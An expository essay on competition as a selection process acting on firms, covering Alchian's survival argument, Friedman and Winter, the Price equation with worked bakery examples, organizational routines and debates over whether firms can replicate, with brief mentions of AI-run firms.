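# Market competition as a selection process acting on firms, human-run and AI-run

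## What does it mean to say that a market selects firms?

Market selection is change in a population of firms caused by some firms surviving and growing more than others in competition. Nobody has to plan it. If bakeries that waste flour lose money and close while thriftier bakeries expand, the average bakery becomes thriftier, even if no baker changes a recipe. The idea is old in economics. Alfred Marshall compared firms to young trees struggling up through the shade of their older rivals, and *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* (Andersen, 2004) builds a more exact theory from that image. Economists developed the theory for firms run by people, but its terms apply equally to AI-run firms, meaning firms in which AI systems do the managing and most of the work, whoever owns them.

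A firm here is an organization that buys labour and materials, sells what it makes from them, and keeps its own accounts. Entry happens when a new firm starts to sell in a market, or when an established one moves in from elsewhere. Growth is an increase in size, and whether a firm has grown can depend on the measure used, since it can raise its sales while cutting its staff. Exit is a firm's disappearance from a market by closure, by liquidation (the sale of its assets to pay its debts) or by absorption into another firm. A firm can therefore exit without failing, as when a thriving start-up sells itself to a larger rival.

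### A test that the firm does not set

A firm that earns more than it spends can pay for new capacity from its revenue, and lenders are more willing to back it. If it spends more than it earns, it runs down its cash, then sells assets, then depends on owners or creditors to put in more money. When they refuse, it exits the market. Some of this selection happens before a firm has sold anything, because prices also guide founders and their financiers in judging which innovations will be profitable (Bloch 2025, *Evolutionary Price Theory*).

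An external selection regime is a test of survival set by the surroundings of the entities that undergo it. A firm chooses its products, wages and aims, but it doesn't choose what customers will pay, what rivals charge, or when the law lets creditors close it down. In a market the test is realized profit, the criterion that the economist Armen Alchian proposed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), and it applies whatever the firm was trying to achieve. How external the test is remains a matter of degree, because powerful participants can sometimes change the rules of selection, as Hodgson and Knudsen point out in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (2006). For example, a firm may successfully lobby for a tariff on its foreign competitors.

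George Price, a population geneticist who counted the rise and fall of firms among his examples of selection, wanted a definition that would work with or without someone choosing. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, defines selection as a process in which the amounts of different things that come out are non-randomly related to some property of the things that went in. The choices of customers and bankers may produce that relation in a market, but the definition doesn't require them. It also excludes pure luck. If a flood closes half the bakeries in a town regardless of how they were run, many firms have exited, but there has been no selection on how wasteful they were.

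### Three conditions

*The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the usual statement of what evolution by selection requires. The members of a population must differ (variation), the differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential success), and there must be a correlation between parents and offspring (heredity). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed a cultural one, so the absence of anything like genes in a firm does not settle whether firms can evolve by selection.

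Lewontin's version required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this requirement is too strong, because only the trait has to be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation, even if height stops affecting success after that. Godfrey-Smith also describes two types that each leave exactly two offspring, but one reproduces sooner. The faster type takes over, although counting offspring per head would not reveal its advantage. This is a good reason to measure a firm's success as a rate per year, since firms have no clear generations. A firm's fitness is therefore its expected survival and growth, including the spread of its ways of working, relative to its rivals. Heredity means that later firms, or later stages of one firm, tend to resemble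 earlier ones.

Philosophers of biology sometimes use "selection" for differential success alone and sometimes for the whole cycle, including inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* labels these usages "focused" and "capacious". Market selection, as defined above, is the focused kind, so markets can select firms whether or not firms evolve as organisms do.

### The Price equation

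Price also found a way to separate selection from everything else that changes a population. In words:

*change in the average of a trait = the part due to selection + the part due to change within the units*

For firms, let $z_i$ be the trait of firm $i$ (say, the percentage of its materials that it wastes) and let $w_i$ be its growth factor, which is its size next year divided by its size this year. A firm that exits has a growth factor of zero. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the change in the firm's own waste over the year. All averages weight each firm by its share of the industry at the start, and a bar marks an average. Then

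$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is the average of $(w_i - \bar{w})(z_i - \bar{z})$. It is negative when firms with above-average waste grow more slowly than average. $\mathrm{E}$ is the weighted average.

If $s_i$ is a firm's share this year, its share next year is $s_i' = s_i w_i/\bar{w}$. The average of $z$ is $\sum s_i z_i$ this year and $\sum s_i'(z_i + \Delta z_i)$ next year. The difference between them splits into the two terms of the equation. The first, $\sum (s_i' - s_i)z_i$, comes only from shifts in share, and the second, $\sum s_i'\Delta z_i$, comes only from changes inside the firms.

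Take three firms of equal size.

| Firm | Waste | Share before | Growth factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 33.3% | 1.2 | 40.0% |
| B | 20% | 33.3% | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| C | 30% | 33.3% | 0.8 | 26.7% |

Average waste starts at 20 per cent and falls to 0.400 × 10 + 0.333 × 20 + 0.267 × 30 = 18.7 per cent with the new shares. No firm has changed, so the second term is zero and the covariance must account for the whole fall. The covariance is (0.2 × −10 + 0 × 0 + −0.2 × 10)/3 = −1.33. Dividing it by the average growth factor, which is 1, gives a fall of 1.33 percentage points.

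*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the covariance is the product of the trait's variance and the slope of the straight line that best relates success to the trait. Here the variance is 66.7 and the slope is −0.02, so each extra percentage point of waste goes with two percentage points less growth. If all three firms wasted the same amount, or if waste made no difference to growth, selection would not change average waste. The slope can also be positive. If the growth factors were reversed, perhaps because a government was bailing out the worst performers, average waste would rise to 21.3 per cent by the same mechanism. Hodgson and Knudsen are right that selection does not imply improvement.

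If firm A instead becomes more wasteful as it grows, with its waste rising from 10 to 14 per cent, the selection term is still −1.33, but the second term is +1.6, and average waste ends up at 20.3 per cent, slightly higher than at the start. It is therefore not enough to check that efficient firms grow and that firms on the whole change little. The firms that grow must also be among those that change little.

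Biologists have argued about how useful the Price equation is. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, discusses the criticism that it is a tautology. He agrees that it is one but does not consider this a fault, since much of mathematics consists of rewriting one quantity in a more useful form. Gardner argues that the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict it. Both seem right. Applied to firms, the equation is a method of accounting and does not explain why firm C shrank. If C had shrunk because its one large customer moved abroad, the covariance would still be −1.33. Firms also differ in many ways at once. Firm A may be both thrifty and well located, and its location may explain its growth. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe call such cases confounded selection and argue that an analysis of a single trait cannot deal with them.

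The equation covers only one step at a time, and Frank notes that in its abstract form it lacks the information needed to follow several rounds of selection. It also requires each unit in the later population to be linked to the earlier one, and in Gardner's derivation every later unit has exactly one parent. Andersen usually treats a firm's "parent" as the same firm a year earlier, which works well for survivors. A new firm has no obvious parent, so an account of a real industry needs to treat entrants separately.

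### Sorting, cumulative selection and learning

Suppose firm C closes and nothing else changes. Average waste across the two remaining firms is 15 per cent. If B closes too, the average is 10, and the process stops. This is sorting, the removal of poor performers from an existing set with nothing copied. (Price called it subset selection. Some biologists use "sorting" differently, for any observed difference in survival whatever its cause.) Each round removes some of the variation that the next round depends on, which is why Hodgson and Knudsen say that such a process must eventually stop. Letting the firms shrink and grow instead of closing them only slows the process. At the growth factors in the table, average waste would be 17.4 per cent after two years and 11.7 after ten, and it would never fall below 10, because no firm in the set wastes less.

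Cumulative selection consists of repeated rounds of selection and copying. Suppose new firms copy A's methods imperfectly, so that some waste 9 per cent and others 11. The firms that waste 9 per cent grow fastest, others copy them, and some of those copies waste 8. After enough rounds, the industry has methods that no firm had at the start. Darwin explained the eye this way, as the product of many small improvements to a patch of light-sensitive tissue, each preserved long enough for the next to build on it.

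Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that market selection contributes little to the design of firms. Incompetent companies go bust, but elimination alone does not build complex design. Stars that explode early also disappear, yet stars do not develop intricate organs for burning longer, because a long-lived star does not pass its longevity on to others. In Yudkowsky's calculation, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and DNA copies itself faithfully enough to persist that long. A company's character depends heavily on its senior people, who do not divide into copies of themselves, and its spin-offs resemble it only loosely. Selection also supplies little information. A test that half of all firms fail supplies one bit, whereas a complicated organizational design takes hundreds of bits to specify. On this view, human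 intelligence supplies almost all of the design, and bankruptcy adds a few bits.

This looks like a strong argument against the idea that blind selection alone could have built the modern corporation, but it has less force against more modest claims. A simple trait, such as low debt, doesn't have to build up over a long time, and sorting can make it common very fast. Hodgson and Knudsen observe that the distribution of firms in an industry could change within days. The argument also relies mainly on how closely a spin-off resembles its parent as its measure of heredity. One reader objected in the comments on the essay that companies copy each other's successful ideas without anything like reproduction. How faithfully they copy, and over how many rounds, is an empirical question.

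The human intelligence in Yudkowsky's account is mostly deliberate learning. A manager who notices the wasted material and reorganizes the cutting room lowers average waste without any shift in market shares. This change belongs in the second term of the Price equation, where Andersen groups innovation, imitation and learning. Learning and selection are easy to confuse from outside, because losses can prompt a manager to reform as well as drive an unreformed firm out, and the industry's average waste falls either way. Learning also supplies the new variation that selection needs to continue. Godfrey-Smith is willing to call a process selection even when the variation is purposeful, though selection may then explain less of the result. But if firms remade themselves completely every year, selection would have nothing stable to act on, because a firm's success last year would be no guide to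 its conduct this year. Evolutionary economists look for the necessary stability in routines, the regular ways of doing things that outlast particular staff.

### What the surroundings supply

Biologists face a similar puzzle about the first groups of cells, which came under selection as groups although they had no means of reproducing as groups. One proposed answer is an ecological scaffold, a structure in the environment that makes groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parent groups when they cannot do so on their own. Groups that depend on the scaffold lose these properties as soon as it disappears.

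A market, together with the law and finance around it, may serve as such a scaffold. Company law separates one firm's assets and debts from another's. Insolvency law ends firms that cannot pay their debts, which frees their staff and equipment for others. Investors fund new firms, often guided by what has worked before. Firms don't have to evolve any of these arrangements themselves. The market fits the role least well on resemblance, since nothing in company law requires a new firm to resemble a successful old one.

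The first question is what, if anything, firms copy from one another or retain over time, and how accurately. The boundaries of the unit of selection are also unclear, because firms merge, split and contain people with their own careers to look after. The strength of selection depends on how steeply growth and survival fall as performance worsens. The slope in the three-firm example was an assumption, and real slopes may be much flatter. Finally, profit is the test, but many traits can accompany profit, and which of them selection favours depends on the customers, creditors and laws a firm faces.

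## How can a market shape firms whose managers aim at something else?

Alchian used the test of realized profit to predict what firms will be like without knowing what anyone in them wants. His 1950 paper came out of a dispute among economists over the textbook theory that a firm maximizes profit by expanding output until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue it brings in. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. Richard Lester later argued that the theory must be wrong because businessmen do not think in its terms, while Fritz Machlup defended it on the grounds that they do. According to Levallois's *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), Alchian considered both positions irrelevant.

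### Why "maximize profit" does not single out an action

Suppose a bakery can open a second shop, with equal chances of earning 100 or losing 40, or it can stay as it is and earn somewhere between 10 and 30. Nobody can say in advance which choice maximizes profit, because the possible outcomes overlap. The second shop has the higher average, but choosing by the average ignores the spread of outcomes, which is itself a decision about how much risk to bear. The goal of maximizing profit would determine the choice only if the worst outcome of one option beat the best outcome of the other. Alchian credits this point to the economist Gerhard Tintner. Looking back, one can still say which choice would have earned more.

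Alchian had met the problem at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. He tested the equations that aircraft makers used to forecast labour costs and found an average error of 25 per cent for a run of 1,000 planes. If two designs differ in cost by 10 per cent, such a forecast is little help in telling which is cheaper.

A market can shape firms whatever their managers aim at, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether their results came from calculation, habit or luck. Alchian compares this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. The comparison is a little misleading, because a race always has a winner, whereas even the best firm in a dying industry may lose money. In a sheltered industry, even the worst may make a profit. Outperforming rivals and covering costs tend to go together only when rivals'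 costs hold down the price.

### Travellers and bakeries

In Alchian's best-known example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, choosing their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that the travellers who keep going will all be on it, although none of them chose it for that reason. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes too, even though no traveller changes course. The successful travellers were only lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight.

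In Alchian's second example, which is closer to business, wages rise and every employer truthfully says that the rise has not led them to change their staffing. The average firm may still end up using less labour per unit of capital. As an illustration, suppose two bakeries have the same output and each machine costs 100 a day.

| Bakery | Workers | Machines | Daily cost at a wage of 100 | Daily cost at a wage of 120 |
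|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 10 | 1 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Machine | 6 | 5 | 1,100 | 1,220 |

If a day's bread sells for 1,250, the hand bakery now loses 50 a day and the machine bakery makes 30. When the hand bakery closes, the industry goes from 2.7 workers per machine to 1.2. In the Price equation, all of this change counts as selection and none as change within the firms. This is why Alchian thought that questionnaires could not settle the dispute between Lester and Machlup. Questionnaires show whether managers adjust, but the industry can adjust even when no manager does.

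The retelling in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* adds the assumption that all the firms start with the same costs. If the hand bakery had instead started out 200 a day cheaper to run, perhaps because it had free premises, the wage rise would have cut its advantage to 120 and it would have survived. Higher wages make labour-heavy firms less likely to survive than before, but don't guarantee that those firms will be the ones to close.

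Alchian says that the economist needs only knowledge of the conditions for survival and a varied set of firms for the market to select from. The examples also depend on firms keeping the same methods, and Sidney Winter, among others, later objected that Alchian had not explained why they would.

### How long luck can last

Luck like the travellers' can last a long time, so a firm's long life is not necessarily evidence of good management. Alchian illustrated this with a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. One player in each pair goes ahead on the first toss, and the pair stops playing as soon as the other draws level. Alchian reported that, on average, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their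 heirs.

These figures are easy to check. Each toss moves the lead up or down by one coin with equal probability. Half the pairs are level after two tosses and stop, and by the fourth toss five-eighths have stopped. For any even number of tosses $n$, the share of pairs that have never yet drawn level is

$$\binom{n}{n/2}\frac{1}{2^n} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

where the approximation is very good once $n$ is large. Eight hours a day comes to 28,800 tosses, so ten years of 365 days come to about 105 million. The formula then gives a share of 0.000078, which leaves 78 of the original million pairs. About 25 remain after a hundred years and 8 after a thousand. Alchian's figures are somewhat higher, though days off would explain most of the gap, since at about 220 playing days a year the numbers are 100 after ten years and 10 after a thousand. The square root is what makes luck last so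 long: playing a hundred times as long leaves a tenth as many pairs, not a hundredth.

The same formula has another consequence, which Alchian does not draw. The longer a pair has lasted, the more likely it is to last another ten years, even though no player has any skill. The chance is 71 per cent for a pair that has lasted ten years and 95 per cent for one that has lasted a century. Old pairs are more likely to last because one player has built up a big lead. The game is fair, so the average lead over all million pairs, counting finished pairs as zero, stays at one coin. After ten years only 78 pairs are still playing, so their leads average nearly 13,000 coins. A firm that has had a run of good luck may have similar reserves, so if old firms fail less often than young ones, it doesn't follow that they are better run.

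Alchian therefore insisted that one can't infer merit from a firm's hundredth birthday without knowing how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. If each toss stands for one important decision and a firm makes one a year, 8 per cent of firms would survive a century by luck alone. If a firm makes one every working day, about 0.5 per cent would. The game is a crude model, since a real firm starts with some capital and doesn't always stake the same amount. Alchian even suggested that one could argue there are fewer old firms than chance would produce.

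Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, suggest that the apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and excessive bureaucracy, may help them by restraining people's biases. They take the persistence of these defects as strong evidence for this. Many firms share these practices, so one firm's luck cannot fully explain their persistence. That persistence would be some evidence that bureaucracy helps if many less bureaucratic rivals had tried and failed. But if nearly all large firms are bureaucratic, including those that fail, then bureaucracy is not associated with success, and its persistence is no evidence that it helps.

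### From survivors to maximizers

Alchian did not believe that managers act at random. In the fuller version of his theory, they copy what successful firms seem to have in common, which would account for customary mark-ups and standard accounting ratios. Some innovate by copying badly. Managers also use trial and error, but Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best available action. He compared them to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may first have to go down to reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a manager cannot tell whether a trial was an improvement.

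Milton Friedman, who had refereed the paper, drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay on the method of economics. In a passage quoted in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), he argues that a business prospers when its behaviour happens to agree with rational and informed maximization of returns. Otherwise it loses resources and can continue only if someone supplies more from outside. He concludes that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" that firms maximize profit. Friedman thought managers could do this without making the calculations, and compared them to an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry.

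Friedman's conclusion goes well beyond Alchian's. Suppose that three bakeries earn 2, 3 and 5, and that the best method would earn 10. All three survive, though none maximizes profit. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that the market also cannot select a method that nobody uses. Even a method in use may stay rare for a long time because, according to Alchian, the prevalence of a practice depends on both how often firms try it and how often it survives. If 10 firms in 1,000 use a method with a 90 per cent chance of survival and the rest use one with a 50 per cent chance, one round of selection leaves 9 firms using the better method and about 495 using the other. Unless the survivors grow or other firms copy them, the better method needs eight rounds to reach a majority, and by then only about eight firms are left.

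Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that intense competition would eliminate firms that fell short of maximizing profit. If rivals keep expanding and undercutting each other, the price falls until only the firms with the lowest costs can earn normal profits, meaning just enough to keep their owners' money in the business. Other firms then lose money, even if they are run fairly well. Enke concluded that in the long run only firms that had "almost or completely" optimized would survive, by luck or skill, and that economists could make predictions about the industry as if every firm knew how to maximize profit. He exempted isolated monopolies from this argument.

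Enke's argument works for some industries, and it explains why the threshold for survival can rise. But competition raises the threshold only to the level of the best firm present. If one bakery makes a loaf for 1.00 and all the others spend more, competition can push the price down to 1.00, but not to 0.80 if nobody has found out how to bake that cheaply. Alchian had already rejected the claim that perfect competition makes positive and maximum profits the same thing, saying that it hides an important difference behind a "very implausible assumption".

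Readers still disagree about what Alchian concluded. Levallois reads his argument as ending with industries made up of maximizing firms, while the Fraser Institute chapter denies that Alchian claimed firms act as if they maximize. The 1950 text supports the second reading, since Alchian warns there that an economist who expects firms to converge on the optimum "may be pushing his luck too far". Alchian may have caused some of the confusion. In a 1996 memoir, reprinted in *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (Alchian 2006), he came much closer to Friedman's view, writing that competitive trial and error "will evolve toward the fittest" and that economists characterize the fittest as profit maximizers.

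### Where does the competition come from?

Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* describes how the economist Edith Penrose attacked the analogy between firms and organisms in 1952. She thought the two had too little in common for the analogy to explain anything, because people in firms have motives and make decisions. She also feared that it gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. As a warning, she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who compared the growth of a large business to growing a prize rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

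Alchian replied in 1953 that the theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He had added the analogy because readers of a draft thought it would help. He seems to be right, since the examples of the travellers and the bakeries don't depend on biology, and Levallois shows that the original paper relies just as much on physics, where a gas has a predictable pressure although its molecules move erratically. Penrose also argued, as Gojon (2023) recounts, that economists who could predict which firms would survive would in effect know how to make profits. Alchian answered that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. For example, someone can know that cheap flour helps a bakery without knowing where to buy it.

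Penrose had a better objection that does not depend on the analogy. Market selection requires competition, and she asked what creates competition if not the desire for profit. According to the HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian answered that she had confused intended profits with realized ones. Only realized profits keep a firm going, so nobody has to seek them.

The competition itself still has to be explained. In the travellers' story, the location of the petrol is fixed in advance. In a market, the hand bakery makes a loss only because a day's bread sells for 1,250, and that price depends on whether other bakers undercut it or enter the trade. If every baker were content with their income, bread might sell for 1,400 and both bakeries would survive. For competition to push the price down, someone has to want more than they have, though it needn't be profit, since a baker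 who expands for prestige puts the same pressure on the price. Motives can therefore be left out when explaining which firms pass a given test, but not when explaining how hard the test is. Penrose later became friendlier to evolutionary economics and told Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if selection is the basis for believing that firms maximize profit, economists "should postulate that basis itself" rather than maximization, which it implies only in certain circumstances. In practice this means modelling a population of firms with different rules of behaviour, specifying how profits turn into growth and how prices respond to total output, and working out what happens. Assuming maximization from the start skips this analysis and so leaves open how long selection takes.

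It also leaves out the possibility that growth changes which firms are profitable. Suppose some farms are suited to potatoes and others to wheat. When potatoes are expensive, the potato farms earn more and expand, until their extra output lowers the price and the wheat farms become more profitable. Firms change prices by growing, whereas travellers don't move the petrol stations by driving past them. Blume and Easley later built a model of the kind Koopmans asked for and found his worry justified, because even when only profit-maximizing firms survive, prices and output may never settle at the levels standard theory predicts.

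## What is passed on, if firms do not breed?

In Alchian's example, the market could move an industry from hand baking to machines because each bakery kept to its own method. Sidney Winter examined this assumption in his doctoral research, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter 1964). According to Gojon, Winter's main complaint was that Alchian had not distinguished actions from rules of action. Profit rewards what a firm has already done, and this changes the industry only if the firm does the same thing again on a larger scale.

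Suppose each bakery in a town tosses a coin to decide whether to stock up on flour, and half stock up just before the price rises. They grow by 20 per cent and the others shrink by 20 per cent, so the bakeries that stocked up have 60 per cent of the trade. Next year every bakery tosses again, and bakeries with about half the trade stock up. In the Price equation, selection added 10 percentage points to the share of trade held by bakeries that stock up, and change within the firms took all 10 away. The gain would have lasted if the bakeries that stocked up had done so every autumn as a rule. Their owners would also have to spend the profit on ovens, since a bakery does not grow if its owner takes the money out.

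The market also tests a rule only under the conditions that occur. In the earlier example, at a wage of 120, machine baking costs 1,220 a day and hand baking 1,300. A baker who always uses machines and a baker who works out the cheaper method every year then both use machines and earn the same profit. Their results differ only if wages fall far enough, say to 80, when hand baking costs 900 and machine baking 980. If the yearly calculation costs anything, the baker who does it may have closed by then. A market can therefore select profitable actions for years without selecting firms that look for them.

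Friedman inferred directly from profitable actions that firms behave like maximizers. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this inference with simple models of an industry and finding that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. According to Gojon, Winter also argued that selection works too slowly to remove every firm that fails to maximize. In *Competition and Selection* (Winter 1987), he called the selection argument a "crutch" for theories based on optimization.

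### Routines

Selection requires firms to repeat their behavior, and there was already evidence that large firms do. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, studied how companies make decisions. They found that managers mostly set inputs, output and prices through standard operating procedures and local problem-solving, and rarely compared all the alternatives. Winter reviewed Cyert and March's book and noticed that it had a realistic firm but no model of the market around it, while his own work had a model of the market but no realistic firm. He and Richard Nelson, a colleague at RAND, eventually combined the two in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter 1982).

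The book's basic unit is the routine, which it models on individual skill. A good baker shapes loaves quickly without being able to explain exactly how, and teaches an apprentice by working alongside. Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, suggest why Nelson and Winter found the comparison attractive. Skilled people are specialized, which makes their behaviour rigid enough for selection to act on. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words, but it can still pass to an apprentice, which provides something like heredity. Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce. The way a night shift divides its work may have settled an old quarrel, and changing it risks reopening the quarrel.

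Some experimental evidence supports group skills of this kind. In 1994 Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan had pairs of people play a cooperative game repeatedly and measured how fast they became. Perfectly rational players would make the same choices in two versions of a problem with the same logical structure. But according to Winter, the players' speed depended on the form in which they had met the problem. The experimenters concluded that organizations store routines as procedural memory, the kind used for skills such as riding a bicycle. But a two-person game is very different from a company, so the experiment is better evidence that people can share a skill than that shared skills explain how large firms behave.

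### One round of competition

The models in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* are Markov processes, in which an industry's state next year depends only on its state this year and on chance. In one of the main versions, all firms sell the same product, and a firm's routines determine how much it produces with each unit of equipment.

Take two bakeries, North and South, with ten ovens each. An oven costs 100,000 a year to run at either bakery, but it produces 120,000 loaves at North and 100,000 at South. The round begins with the two bakeries producing 2.2 million loaves in total. This output then determines the price. If the town spends 2.09 million a year on bread whatever the price, a loaf sells for 0.95. North then makes a profit of 14,000 per oven, and South loses 5,000 per oven.

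The next step is search. In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms look for new routines when their results are disappointing and stop when they find one that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. In other versions of the theory, they spend steadily on research. A search may produce an invention, a copy of a rival's method or nothing, depending partly on luck. Suppose South finds nothing this year. The last step is investment. North spends its profit of 140,000 on an eleventh oven, while South cannot afford to replace one that has worn out.

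The next round starts from these figures. The bakeries now produce 2.22 million loaves, the price drops to 0.94, and South loses about 5,900 per oven although it works exactly as before. Average output per oven has risen from 110,000 loaves to 111,000, entirely through selection.

If South had instead copied North's routines perfectly, every oven would yield 120,000 loaves. Selection would account for only 1,000 of the 10,000 extra loaves per oven, and copying for the other 9,000. The price would fall to 0.87, and both bakeries would earn a profit of 4,500 per oven. If South had closed only half the gap, it would get 110,000 loaves from each oven but still lose about 500 per oven, because the extra bread would push the price down to 0.90. These numbers are invented, but in such a model the accuracy of copying can matter far more than the growth of the better firm.

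### Replicators and interactors

In biology, genes are copied from one generation to the next, but it is whole organisms that starve or get eaten. The philosopher David Hull called the things that are copied replicators. An interactor is a thing that interacts with its surroundings as a unit, and the results determine which replicators become more common. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) treats the habits of individuals and the routines of groups as replicators, and the firm as the interactor for its routines. On this view, a firm does not need offspring as long as a profitable firm's routines become more common, either because the firm expands or because other firms copy them.

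Hodgson and Knudsen borrow four conditions from the anthropologist Robert Aunger to decide what counts as copying. The source must help cause the copy, the copy must be like the source in the relevant respects, the information that makes them alike must come from the source, and one thing must become two. A second branch that learns its night-shift system from the first meets all four conditions. Two bakeries that buy the same oven and independently settle on the same baking times do not meet all four, because neither learned from the other.

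Their conditions for an interactor concern which things disappear together. If a firm closes, its routines will probably disappear too, but most things outside it will survive. The habits of individual staff are not components of the firm in this sense, because a baker whose employer fails still has a baker's habits. A team within a firm is not usually an interactor, since it seldom outlasts the firm. Finally, the firm's own properties must affect how many successors its routines have.

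The condition that routines disappear with their firm can only apply to the firm's own copy. If rivals have already adopted the night-shift system, it will survive the bakery that invented it. Copying between firms helps routines spread, but it also means the failure of one firm does less to remove them.

### How accurate are the copies?

Hodgson and Knudsen accept that habits and routines don't last as long as genes and are copied much less accurately. They cite case studies of how practices spread but give no error rates, so any ranking of the channels is rough.

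A firm probably passes on its routines most accurately by continuing to operate from year to year. New recruits learn habits that fit those of their colleagues, and each person's actions prompt the next person's. In a comment on *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (Foss 2006), Brayden King gives the example of McDonald's, where staff turnover is high but quality stays consistent, down to the amount of ketchup on a bun. Another commenter, a consultant, had seen firms succeed at a product launch, for example, and then fail to repeat it because they did not understand how they had done it. A firm's success therefore does not always come from a routine that the firm or anyone else could copy.

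According to Hodgson and Knudsen, copying a routine successfully usually takes written instructions and a lot of personal example, advice and contact, and the receiving organization has to be flexible enough to absorb the routine. A growing firm can arrange all of this when it opens a branch, by sending experienced staff along with the manual. A franchise, in which a company licenses other people to run its business model, relies more on contracts and inspections. Franchising works well in fast food, where customers value getting the same thing everywhere, but this is weak evidence that anyone could copy a research laboratory. Franchisees do not usually license franchisees of their own, but the parent company can still make new outlets resemble its best existing ones, and doing this repeatedly would be a form of cumulative selection.

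There is more opinion than measurement on how closely spin-offs, new firms that come out of old ones, resemble their parents. Yudkowsky thinks the resemblance is loose. The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, saying that a spin-off may be nothing like its parent and lack whatever made the parent good. Neither offers data. A group that leaves together and continues the same work presumably preserves more of the parent than a division with new managers and new staff.

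New employees and consultants can both carry routines to an unrelated firm. A new employee brings individual skills more or less intact, but a routine also depends on what the employee's old colleagues did, and they stayed behind. A consultant who has seen a practice in several firms may be better at telling which parts of it are essential and which are peculiar to one firm, but leaves before the new habits have had much time to form. In both cases, Hodgson and Knudsen regard the receiving firm's existing habits and beliefs as critical. They also report that routines rarely survive a takeover intact, even though the buyer owns the whole organization that used them.

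Imitation from outside is probably the least accurate way to pass on anything complicated. A rival can copy a bakery's opening hours exactly, but it can't see how the night shift coordinates its work. Individuals are good at imitating one another because that ability evolved over millions of years. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that complex organizations are very recent, and many may be poor at identifying which of another organization's practices matter.

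### Why excellent firms do not clone themselves

Some companies stay much more efficient than others for a long time, and Branwen asks why the best ones do not clone themselves and take over one industry after another. If companies reproduced as bacteria do, all of today's firms might descend from a single firm that existed fifty years ago. Branwen answers that companies vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate, because they consist of people and have no "corporate DNA" to copy. Many cannot even preserve their own character as they age. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues, however, that AI workers' knowledge could be copied exactly.

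A simpler explanation for some of the missing clones is that an owner has little reason to set up an independent competitor when a new branch would keep the profits in the firm. A chain of 500 bakeries has cloned its first shop 499 times, though it counts as one company. But chains mostly stay in the trade they know, so Branwen's point holds for excellence in general. Branwen also claims that, apart from gains from new technology, the average company is little more efficient than the average company fifty years ago. This is hard to assess because many routines consist of knowing how to use a technology.

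*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* compares firms unfavourably with organisms, whose DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection cannot accumulate over more than about four generations. For example, if each copy keeps 70 per cent of its source's advantage, only 24 per cent remains after four copies. Yudkowsky adds that even if companies replicated perfectly, they would have had at most ten generations. If half of all firms failed in each generation, that would supply ten bits of selection, which is enough to pick the best of 1,024 existing designs but far short of the hundreds of bits he credits to human designers.

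Bankruptcy also gives little information about what went wrong. As Branwen explains, a company makes millions of decisions and then either survives or fails. Its failure doesn't reveal whether the trouble was the accountant, the location, the research budget or a new regulation. Comparing many firms can reveal which decisions tend to go with survival, but this is slow and expensive.

### Routines as the lineage

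One reply to Yudkowsky is to count generations of routines instead of firms. When a second bakery adopts a method, the method has reproduced without anyone founding a company. Suppose one firm in 1,000 uses a better routine. If users grow slightly faster than non-users, so that the ratio of users to non-users rises by 3 per cent a year, the routine takes 234 years to reach half the firms. If other firms copy it fast enough to double the ratio every year, it takes ten years.

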